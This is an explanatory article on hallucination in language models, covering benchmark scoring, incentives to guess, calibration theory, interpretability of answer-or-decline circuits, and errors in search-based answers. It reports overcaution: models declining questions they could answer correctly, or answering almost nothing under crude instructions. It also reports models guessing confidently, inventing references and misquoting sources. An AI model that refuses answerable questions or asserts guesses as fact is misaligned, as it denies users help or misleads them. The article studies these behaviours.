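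The models get no documents and no tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the answers. For one question, the models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

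A model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models in the original paper. But even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The hallucination rate has a similar weakness, because a model can lower it by answering very few questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. It must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly, so its low rate reflects caution and doesn't measure how much it knows.

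### Knowing most and erring least

Artificial Analysis now uses version 1.1 of the test, whose revised questions lower models' scores by about two points on average. Around 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The firm's summary does not give Carbon's accuracy, but it follows from the other two figures. If c is the percentage right, the percentage wrong is 0.11 × (100 − c), and the difference between the two is 54. Solving for c gives about 59% right and 5% wrong, compared with 68% and 22% for Fable 5.1, the most accurate model.

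Fable answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable's.

The same calculation works for older models. The table uses figures published by Artificial Analysis and by Jackson and colleagues, with missing figures calculated from them. For Gemini 3 Pro, it combines a published accuracy of 54% with the net score. "Neither" covers partial answers and abstentions. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

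| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

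Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, but Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and Fable's was 69%. Fable answered far more questions correctly, so its errors made up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Ranking the two by hallucination rate alone would make Haiku look much more reliable, although it got more questions wrong than right.

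Which of the two leading models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Fable wins because it has more correct answers. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and on that measure Carbon wins by eight points. The two are equal when the penalty is a little over half the value of a correct answer. Fable may be the better choice for a quiz team that can easily discard bad suggestions, while Carbon would suit a biographer who has no time to check every date.

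A more knowledgeable model isn't necessarily more cautious. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 on the older version of the test (67.2% versus 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% versus 63.6%). The two changes cancelled out in the net score. When the firm launched the benchmark, it found that larger models usually knew more but were not always more reliable.

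Anthropic's scores, as on GPQA Diamond, include some answers from a second model that takes over when a safety filter flags a question. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this switch on about 8% of tasks across its whole index for the earlier Fable 5.

### From 4.8 to 54 in a year

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The record was 33 by June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 40 at its launch. GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September, before Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the revised questions.

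The net score rose by 41 points both from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon and from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1. Google's gain came mostly from its models no longer answering questions they would have got wrong, with about 36 points from fewer wrong answers and 5 from more correct ones. Anthropic's came mostly from its models learning many more answers, with about 32 points from more correct answers and 9 from fewer wrong ones.

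These sums are approximate because the questions changed, but the change is far too small to explain the gains. Artificial Analysis also tried the original questions on leading models of 2025 and used the results to keep the test hard. Questions that those models happened to miss were more likely to stay in, which may have put the 2025 models at a disadvantage against later ones.

High scores on general tests are a poor guide to hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows the model leading the firm's overall index with a score of 65. But Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in that index and avoiding hallucination only 5%, so a model could lead it even if it often guessed when it didn't know the answer.

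### What the hard questions leave out

Fable's 22% may not match how often it is wrong in everyday use. The test questions are deliberately hard, and people mostly ask easier ones. The models also have to answer without web search, which many chatbots now use when they lack a fact. On the other hand, ordinary users seldom tell a chatbot to decline unless it is confident, so the test may encourage more caution than a normal conversation does.

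Short answers also differ from the long ones that people often want. Monperrus's test, which used the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus", is closer to an ordinary request. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no factual errors. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four and Grok 4 nine. The errors included awards that Monperrus never received and an invented interest in photography.

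Monperrus checked only one biography from each model, all of the same person, which is too little evidence to conclude that thirteen models had stopped hallucinating. The shortest biography, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, but it was one-eighth as long as the longest, and a shorter biography has fewer places for a mistake. Qwen3-235B wrote no biography and replied that no widely recognised person had that name. Monperrus accepted this as true but considered it a different kind of failure.

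### Errors in everyday conversations

Developers can measure errors in real conversations because they have access to them. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, that shows how factually accurate answers to real ChatGPT requests were when web browsing was available.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
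|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A low error rate per claim can still mean that users see errors often, because one response contains several claims. GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response and got 12.9% of its claims wrong, or about one false claim per response on average. GPT-5 Thinking averaged about one false claim for every three responses. Only 4.8% of its responses contained a major false claim, so most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

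These rates are well below those on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5 got about half the questions wrong. The difference doesn't show how much browsing helps, since the questions were easier too and OpenAI counted claims instead of whole answers.

Later figures are lower, at least per claim. According to Aigazine, a secondary source citing the GPT-5.2 system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of its responses, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The prompts were meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

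The apparent fall from 4.5% to 0.8% is unreliable, because only figures within the same card can safely be compared. The newer card also includes GPT-5 Thinking, with 1.1% of claims wrong and major errors in 7.3% of responses. The first figure is much lower than the same model's result in August 2025, and the second is higher. The prompts or the marking must have changed, unless OpenAI had altered the model itself. Within the newer card, GPT-5.2 improved modestly on GPT-5.

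Another model does the marking, so the results depend on how well it spots errors. Aigazine mentions an AI grader with web access. Monperrus tested how well models could find errors in the biographies when given a list of the known mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of them and GPT-4o mini only 34%. A grader without such a list has a harder task, and any false claims it misses make the published rate look better than it should.

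Some of the figures published for 2026 give only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. In conversations where users had reported a factual error, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. These conversations probably contain more errors than average, because a user had already found one. Without the starting rate, a cut of 37.3% could mean that the share of false claims fell from 10% to about 6%, or from 1% to about 0.6%.

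## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A chatbot that doesn't know a fact can say so, but it often guesses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

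In a *Nature* paper published in April 2026, four researchers argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, even when the training text contains no errors. Tests that count only right answers then reward guessing, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. The same team had posted an earlier version of the argument in September 2025, and three of the four have worked at OpenAI.

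### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues start with a simpler task than writing, in which a program must classify plausible texts as valid or as errors. Half of the test texts come from the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. "I don't know" counts as valid. Random guessing would misclassify about half of the texts.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If E is the number of possible errors and V the number of valid texts, the rule is to call a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The main theorem links the model's score on this test to the errors it makes when it writes:

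Error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The factor of two comes from the test's mix of texts, half of which are errors. The model misclassifies an error when it gives it a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes a misclassified error more than twice as often as it appears there. The model can also misclassify valid texts by giving them too little probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts the same total probability as the training data does. Valid texts can take up only a small part of this total, so most of it goes to errors.

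For example, if somebody's birthday never appears in the training data, no program can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and the misclassification rate is close to a half. Under the theorem, doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 100%, as we would expect from a model that picks a date at random.

The last two terms weaken the bound. V/E is tiny for birthdays, where wrong dates vastly outnumber valid replies, but it is large for yes-or-no questions, so the formula is not very informative for them. The other term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often training texts lie above the probability threshold with how often the model's own texts do. Kalai and colleagues liken this to checking whether, over all the days when a weather forecaster put the chance of rain above some level, the average forecast matched how often it rained.

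Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the training penalty, and optimisation would tend to find that improvement. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its output no longer resembles the training text. The theorem therefore explains why a freshly pretrained model makes errors, but it doesn't show that a finished chatbot must make them. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

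The comparison with judging also predicts which errors models will make. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a simple rule, but a model that reads tokens is badly suited to applying it. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a better model design can't supply one that is missing from the training data.

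### Facts that appear only once

Developers can estimate how many facts their training data lacks, even though they can't list them. The method, which goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, relies on the fact that many items appearing only once in a sample are a sign that many more are missing from it. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once. Then the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new is roughly 20%.

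Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many other birthdays the model never saw, and it has to guess those. It may have memorised every birthday it saw once. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training can't depend on an answer that the data lacks, so we can imagine drawing the missing birthdays at random after training has finished.

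The result holds under several assumptions:

- Right answers are random and unrelated to one another, so nothing about one person's birthday helps with another's.
- The training data contains no errors, and its questions come from the same distribution as the ones users ask.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The model declines about as often as the training data does, which follows if it is calibrated.

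Kalai and colleagues expect a higher error rate with real training data, because it contains mistakes and states facts in many ways. They acknowledge that their least realistic assumption is that training questions match the questions users ask.

The full bound also subtracts three corrections from the share of facts seen once. The first allows for lucky guesses and is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The second allows for chance in the sample and is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a billion examples, it is also about half a point, so the two corrections together reduce a 20% share to about 19%. With only 10,000 examples, the second correction is 90 points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The third correction is δ again.

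This bound cannot be made much stronger in general, because a simple algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the share of facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but their version did not include questions from a user or the option to decline to answer.

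Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. They also made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as the theory predicts. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the test on a leading chatbot, because that would require counting facts in its training data.

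Kalai and colleagues note that their account doesn't easily explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, and few titles should be facts seen once. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, in which leading models failed to recall many facts they had encoded, supports that suggestion. The share of facts seen once may therefore greatly underestimate how often a model goes wrong.

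### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise guess. Whether developers want that depends partly on how they measure success.

When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a model never scores higher by declining to answer than by guessing. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and both know 600 of the answers. The cautious model declines the remaining 400, while the guesser answers them all and gets 10% right. The guesser scores 64% and the cautious model 60%, although the guesser gave 360 false answers and the cautious model gave none. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than declining.

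Kalai and colleagues show the effect in two small OpenAI models, using SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52% of the questions. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The team also looked at how ten influential benchmarks treat "I don't know", including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, gives some. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests, and its instructions could lead the grader to give "I don't know" 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

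This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. Developers don't simply train on these ten tests, and the paper doesn't compare the results of training the same model under two scoring rules. The rise in net scores on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that does penalise errors, fits the idea that developers improve what they measure, but better models could also explain some of the rise.

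### Penalties and thresholds

A test can discourage guessing by taking away points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only when p is above the threshold

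t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1, as in the net score, gives a t of 1/2. A penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. The table shows the expected score for an answer with a 60%, 80% or 95% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
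| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for leaving the question blank. If t is 0.75, a candidate should answer only when more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to understand and used it in their experiment.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it or once did, including the American SAT and India's engineering entrance exam. The size of the penalty should depend on how much harm the error would do. For example, a model should lose fewer points for inventing the meaning of an acronym than for overstating how many people a lift can carry.

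### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a developer who cares about test scores would adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They ran four models at their default settings on 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

The technique was a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the user the first answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". The table shows each model's results without and with the check. The score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

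| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers and about thirty fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Most people who need facts would accept that exchange. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, and the other three models' accuracy fell too, so a company that adopted the check would look worse on leaderboards that report accuracy, the usual measure.

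After the check, GPT-5 was still wrong on about 14% of questions, giving two matching answers that were both false.

### Telling the model the rules

If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, the model can't adjust its caution to match. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question. One prompt might give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know". Another might give points only for right answers, so the model should make its best guess.

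They repeated the experiment with such instructions. With no penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.50 without the check and 0.51 with it. With a penalty of 1, it scored 0.18 without the check and 0.30 with it. The check helped all four models at every penalty, so developers no longer had to give up accuracy to adopt it.

When wrong answers carried no penalty, the check served a different purpose. Declining had no benefit, so the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers, and the small gain in accuracy came from having a second attempt. With the open rubric, the system could determine whether to use the check for declining or for choosing between answers.

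Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, so it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly. GPT-5-mini changed most. In the researchers' own run, its accuracy was 16.0% when the question stated no rule, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When the models were told to guess, its accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%, but most of the extra answers were wrong, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

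With one exception, the models declined more often each time the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't decline often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. The team calls the missing skill behavioural calibration, which means answering when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold and declining when it is below. Testers can measure this by scoring a model at several thresholds, without asking it to put a number on its confidence.

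### What happens inside the model

Incentives explain why a model might guess, but not how a particular network answers one question and declines another. Researchers have begun to trace this by examining the numbers a network computes as it processes a question. They look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the answer changes.

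*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports features inside a model that respond to whether it recognises a person, film or other subject. Strengthening them could make a chat model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about subjects it didn't. The researchers had found these features in the pretrained version of the model, before it was trained as an assistant. Apparently, the model developed a signal for unfamiliar names during pretraining and learned to use it during chat training.

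Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. A circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active by default. When the model is asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the circuit and the model answers. When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

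The mechanism can also misfire when researchers don't intervene. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model has little other information about the person. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy did not write. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This may partly explain the puzzle about references, since the name of an author mentioned on many pages tends to be familiar even when the model can't produce the titles. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

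In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights each. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin a refusal. The difference correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer. Many of the questions had no answer, for instance because the test's creators had removed a necessary document. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of these.

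Typically, about 5% of each network's components determined whether it answered or declined. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Doubling or tripling the strength of the later components reduced unwarranted answers but increased unwarranted refusals. Even multiplying their strength by 1,000 did not eliminate unwarranted answers.

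The networks contained useful information about which questions had no answer. A small classifier that used the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models alone, and it cut the rate of unwarranted refusals from 32% to about 13%. The models could therefore have declined more accurately than they did, as one would expect if training had done little to reward accurate refusals.

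Anthropic found that the model refuses by default unless it recognizes the subject of the question, while Nguyen and colleagues found a tendency to answer that later components work against. The two studies used different models and questions, so both descriptions may be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not explain a false birthday or dissertation title, where a right answer exists but the model has failed to recall it.

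### The cost of declining too often

A chatbot can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, and crude instructions can make a model decline most questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested models on PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises obscure facts. With no special instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered only 29%. The share of wrong answers fell to 22%, but the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, a small Llama model answered 0.2% of the questions.

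Their alternative prompt asked the model for its confidence, added some principles of honest communication and stated the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of the answers it would have got right. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it has more than a 70% chance of being right, but GPT-5 mini's answers were right about 65% of the time. It would have scored higher by never answering, which shows the same overconfidence that Kalai and colleagues found. For this model, showing only the answers with the highest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt, though the prompt did better on the other two models.

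With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions. Whether that was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 1 point, the plain instruction and the longer prompt both score about 0.16 points per question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the plain instruction scores about 0.03 and the longer prompt −0.24. A user checking drug doses might prefer the chatbot that answers 29% of the time.

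The evidence so far is mixed on whether training with penalties reduces guessing. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model Qwen3-14B for right answers and penalise it for wrong ones, with the threshold stated in each prompt. None of the training changes they compared gave a consistent gain. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with a simpler filter, and reduced errors among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, which it had not been trained on, the selector did worse than always declining. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions on a single machine, so the result is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve.

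A model that never goes beyond its training data can't make discoveries, because a discovery is by definition missing from that data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once, then asked them to propose chemical formulas or changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on a larger share of such facts consistently made more discoveries, which the researchers counted by comparing the proposals with results newer than the training data. In their theory, if plausible new statements have an even chance of being true, a model will produce one hallucination for every discovery. That rate may be good for a laboratory that can test each proposal but terrible for somebody who just wants a fact.

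### Users who state no penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a scoring rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to respect a confidence threshold in tests and still guess when a user asks about Tobias Rennick without stating one.

A company could put a threshold in the system prompt, but the same number would then apply to both quiz questions and medical questions. The alternative is to test whether a model can work out from an ordinary question how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues consider this possible but difficult, because people would have to agree on how to score different harms.

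Users may also reward guessing. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance, and research suggesting that human feedback sometimes favours convincing answers over true ones. If users do reward guessing, new benchmark scoring rules would remove only part of the incentive. A company whose chatbot scored well under an open rubric might still lose customers to a rival whose chatbot always gives an answer.

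### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination can never be eliminated. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the right answers. It shows that no language model can learn every function a computer can calculate, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong.

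Proofs of this type often use a diagonal argument, which starts with a numbered list of all possible models. The right answers are then defined so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer questions from a fixed table, do arithmetic with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would be very limited, but it would never hallucinate. They argue that errors are inevitable only for pretrained models that match their training text, and they see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero.

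The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A system that has to answer everything will make mistakes, but it can avoid them if it may decline some questions. Imamura shows that the mathematical limit then becomes a limit on how much the system can answer. When asked whether a standard formal theory of arithmetic proves a given statement, no computer program can say yes for every statement the theory proves and no for every statement it refutes, even if it may decline all the others. A program that never errs must therefore decline some questions that have a definite answer.

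Other papers mean something different when they call hallucination inevitable. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that a model must fail on some inputs but argues that these failures can be made too rare to matter. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hallucination as excess confidence, so even a lucky guess that is correct can count as a hallucination. Its theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model must ever give a false answer.

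These proofs concern worst cases, such as arithmetic statements that no program can settle. They don't predict how often a chatbot will get a birthday wrong, because a birthday is easy to look up once somebody has written it down.

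## What changes when a chatbot can search

Most chatbots can now search the web and use what they find in their answers, a technique that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

Search helps a great deal with short questions about obscure facts. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The two runs used different settings, so search may not explain the whole difference. But the higher score leaves little room for improvement, since SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%.

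Search also gives a model facts newer than its training data. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The other three were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

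### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user asks again when Tobias Rennick died, this time with search switched on. The model first has to decide whether to search. If it relies on memory when it shouldn't, the answer may be out of date. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example. In May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini who the pope was. Gemini named Francis, who had died in April, and gave no links. When an answer has no links, the model may not have searched.

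Next the model writes a query, perhaps "Tobias Rennick engineer death". If the user has wrongly said that Rennick died in 1891, the query may include the wrong year and miss the right page. Stanford HAI's researchers tested how such mistakes affect models by adding one false detail to each question. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Users often can't see the query, but asking again in neutral words can expose the problem, as it can with sycophancy.

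The search returns a list of pages, and the system chooses some of them. It may choose a page about a different Rennick, an old page or a false one. In 2025, the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, and Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the date and publisher of each source.

Finding the right page seems to be the hardest part of answering with search, at least for news. Stanford HAI reports that researchers classified 1,497 wrong answers from their test. In 38.8% of them the model had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page about a related but different matter. When a model did find a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

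The chatbots did worst on questions in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five regional services. One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the model answered 10%, drawing on an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%. The user would have had little reason to suspect that the answer came from a different source.

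The model then has to read the pages, and it may not receive all of the text. Fan and colleagues report that the models they tested couldn't directly open PDF files found by a search. A model can also misread a page that it does receive. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A reader has to open the page and find the passage to notice the error.

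The model can combine several pages with what it learned in training, and the answer doesn't show which parts came from where. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Most errors of this kind are harder to see. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying "drastic pay reductions" when the actual words were "savage pay cuts". Searching the cited page for the exact words will expose an altered quotation.

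Finally, the system may attach the wrong page to a sentence, or the model may generate a web address that doesn't exist. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but it had used only three of them, and one of the others was about a mumps outbreak. Anyone who clicks on such a link will see the problem, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

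### True, real and supported

A reader can ask three things about a cited answer: whether the claim is true, whether the cited page exists, and whether the page supports the claim. Any one of these can be the source of the trouble:

- The parish history misprints the year of Rennick's death as 1898, and the chatbot repeats 1898 with a link to it. The page exists and supports the claim, but the claim is false.
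- The chatbot correctly gives 1889 but cites an article that nobody wrote, so the question of support doesn't arise.
- The chatbot correctly gives 1889 and links to a real page about Rennick's bridges, which doesn't mention Rennick's death. The claim is true and the page exists, but it doesn't support the claim.

A reader can detect an invented article by clicking on the link, and an unsupported claim by reading the cited page. The reader needs a second, independent source to detect a misprint on the page itself.

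Published error rates often cover only one or two of these properties. A study that measures whether the cited pages support a chatbot's statements will count a true statement as a failure if the chatbot cited the wrong page, and will pass a false statement that the chatbot copied accurately from the page it cited.

### The same models with and without search

HalluHard is a benchmark with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, academic research and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the chatbot has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging system built on GPT-5-mini fetches and reads the source. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, they look for software packages and functions that don't exist.

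They ran two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, with and without search. The first figure in each table cell is without search, and the second is with it. The last two columns cover only the questions about academic research.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% → 30.2% | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
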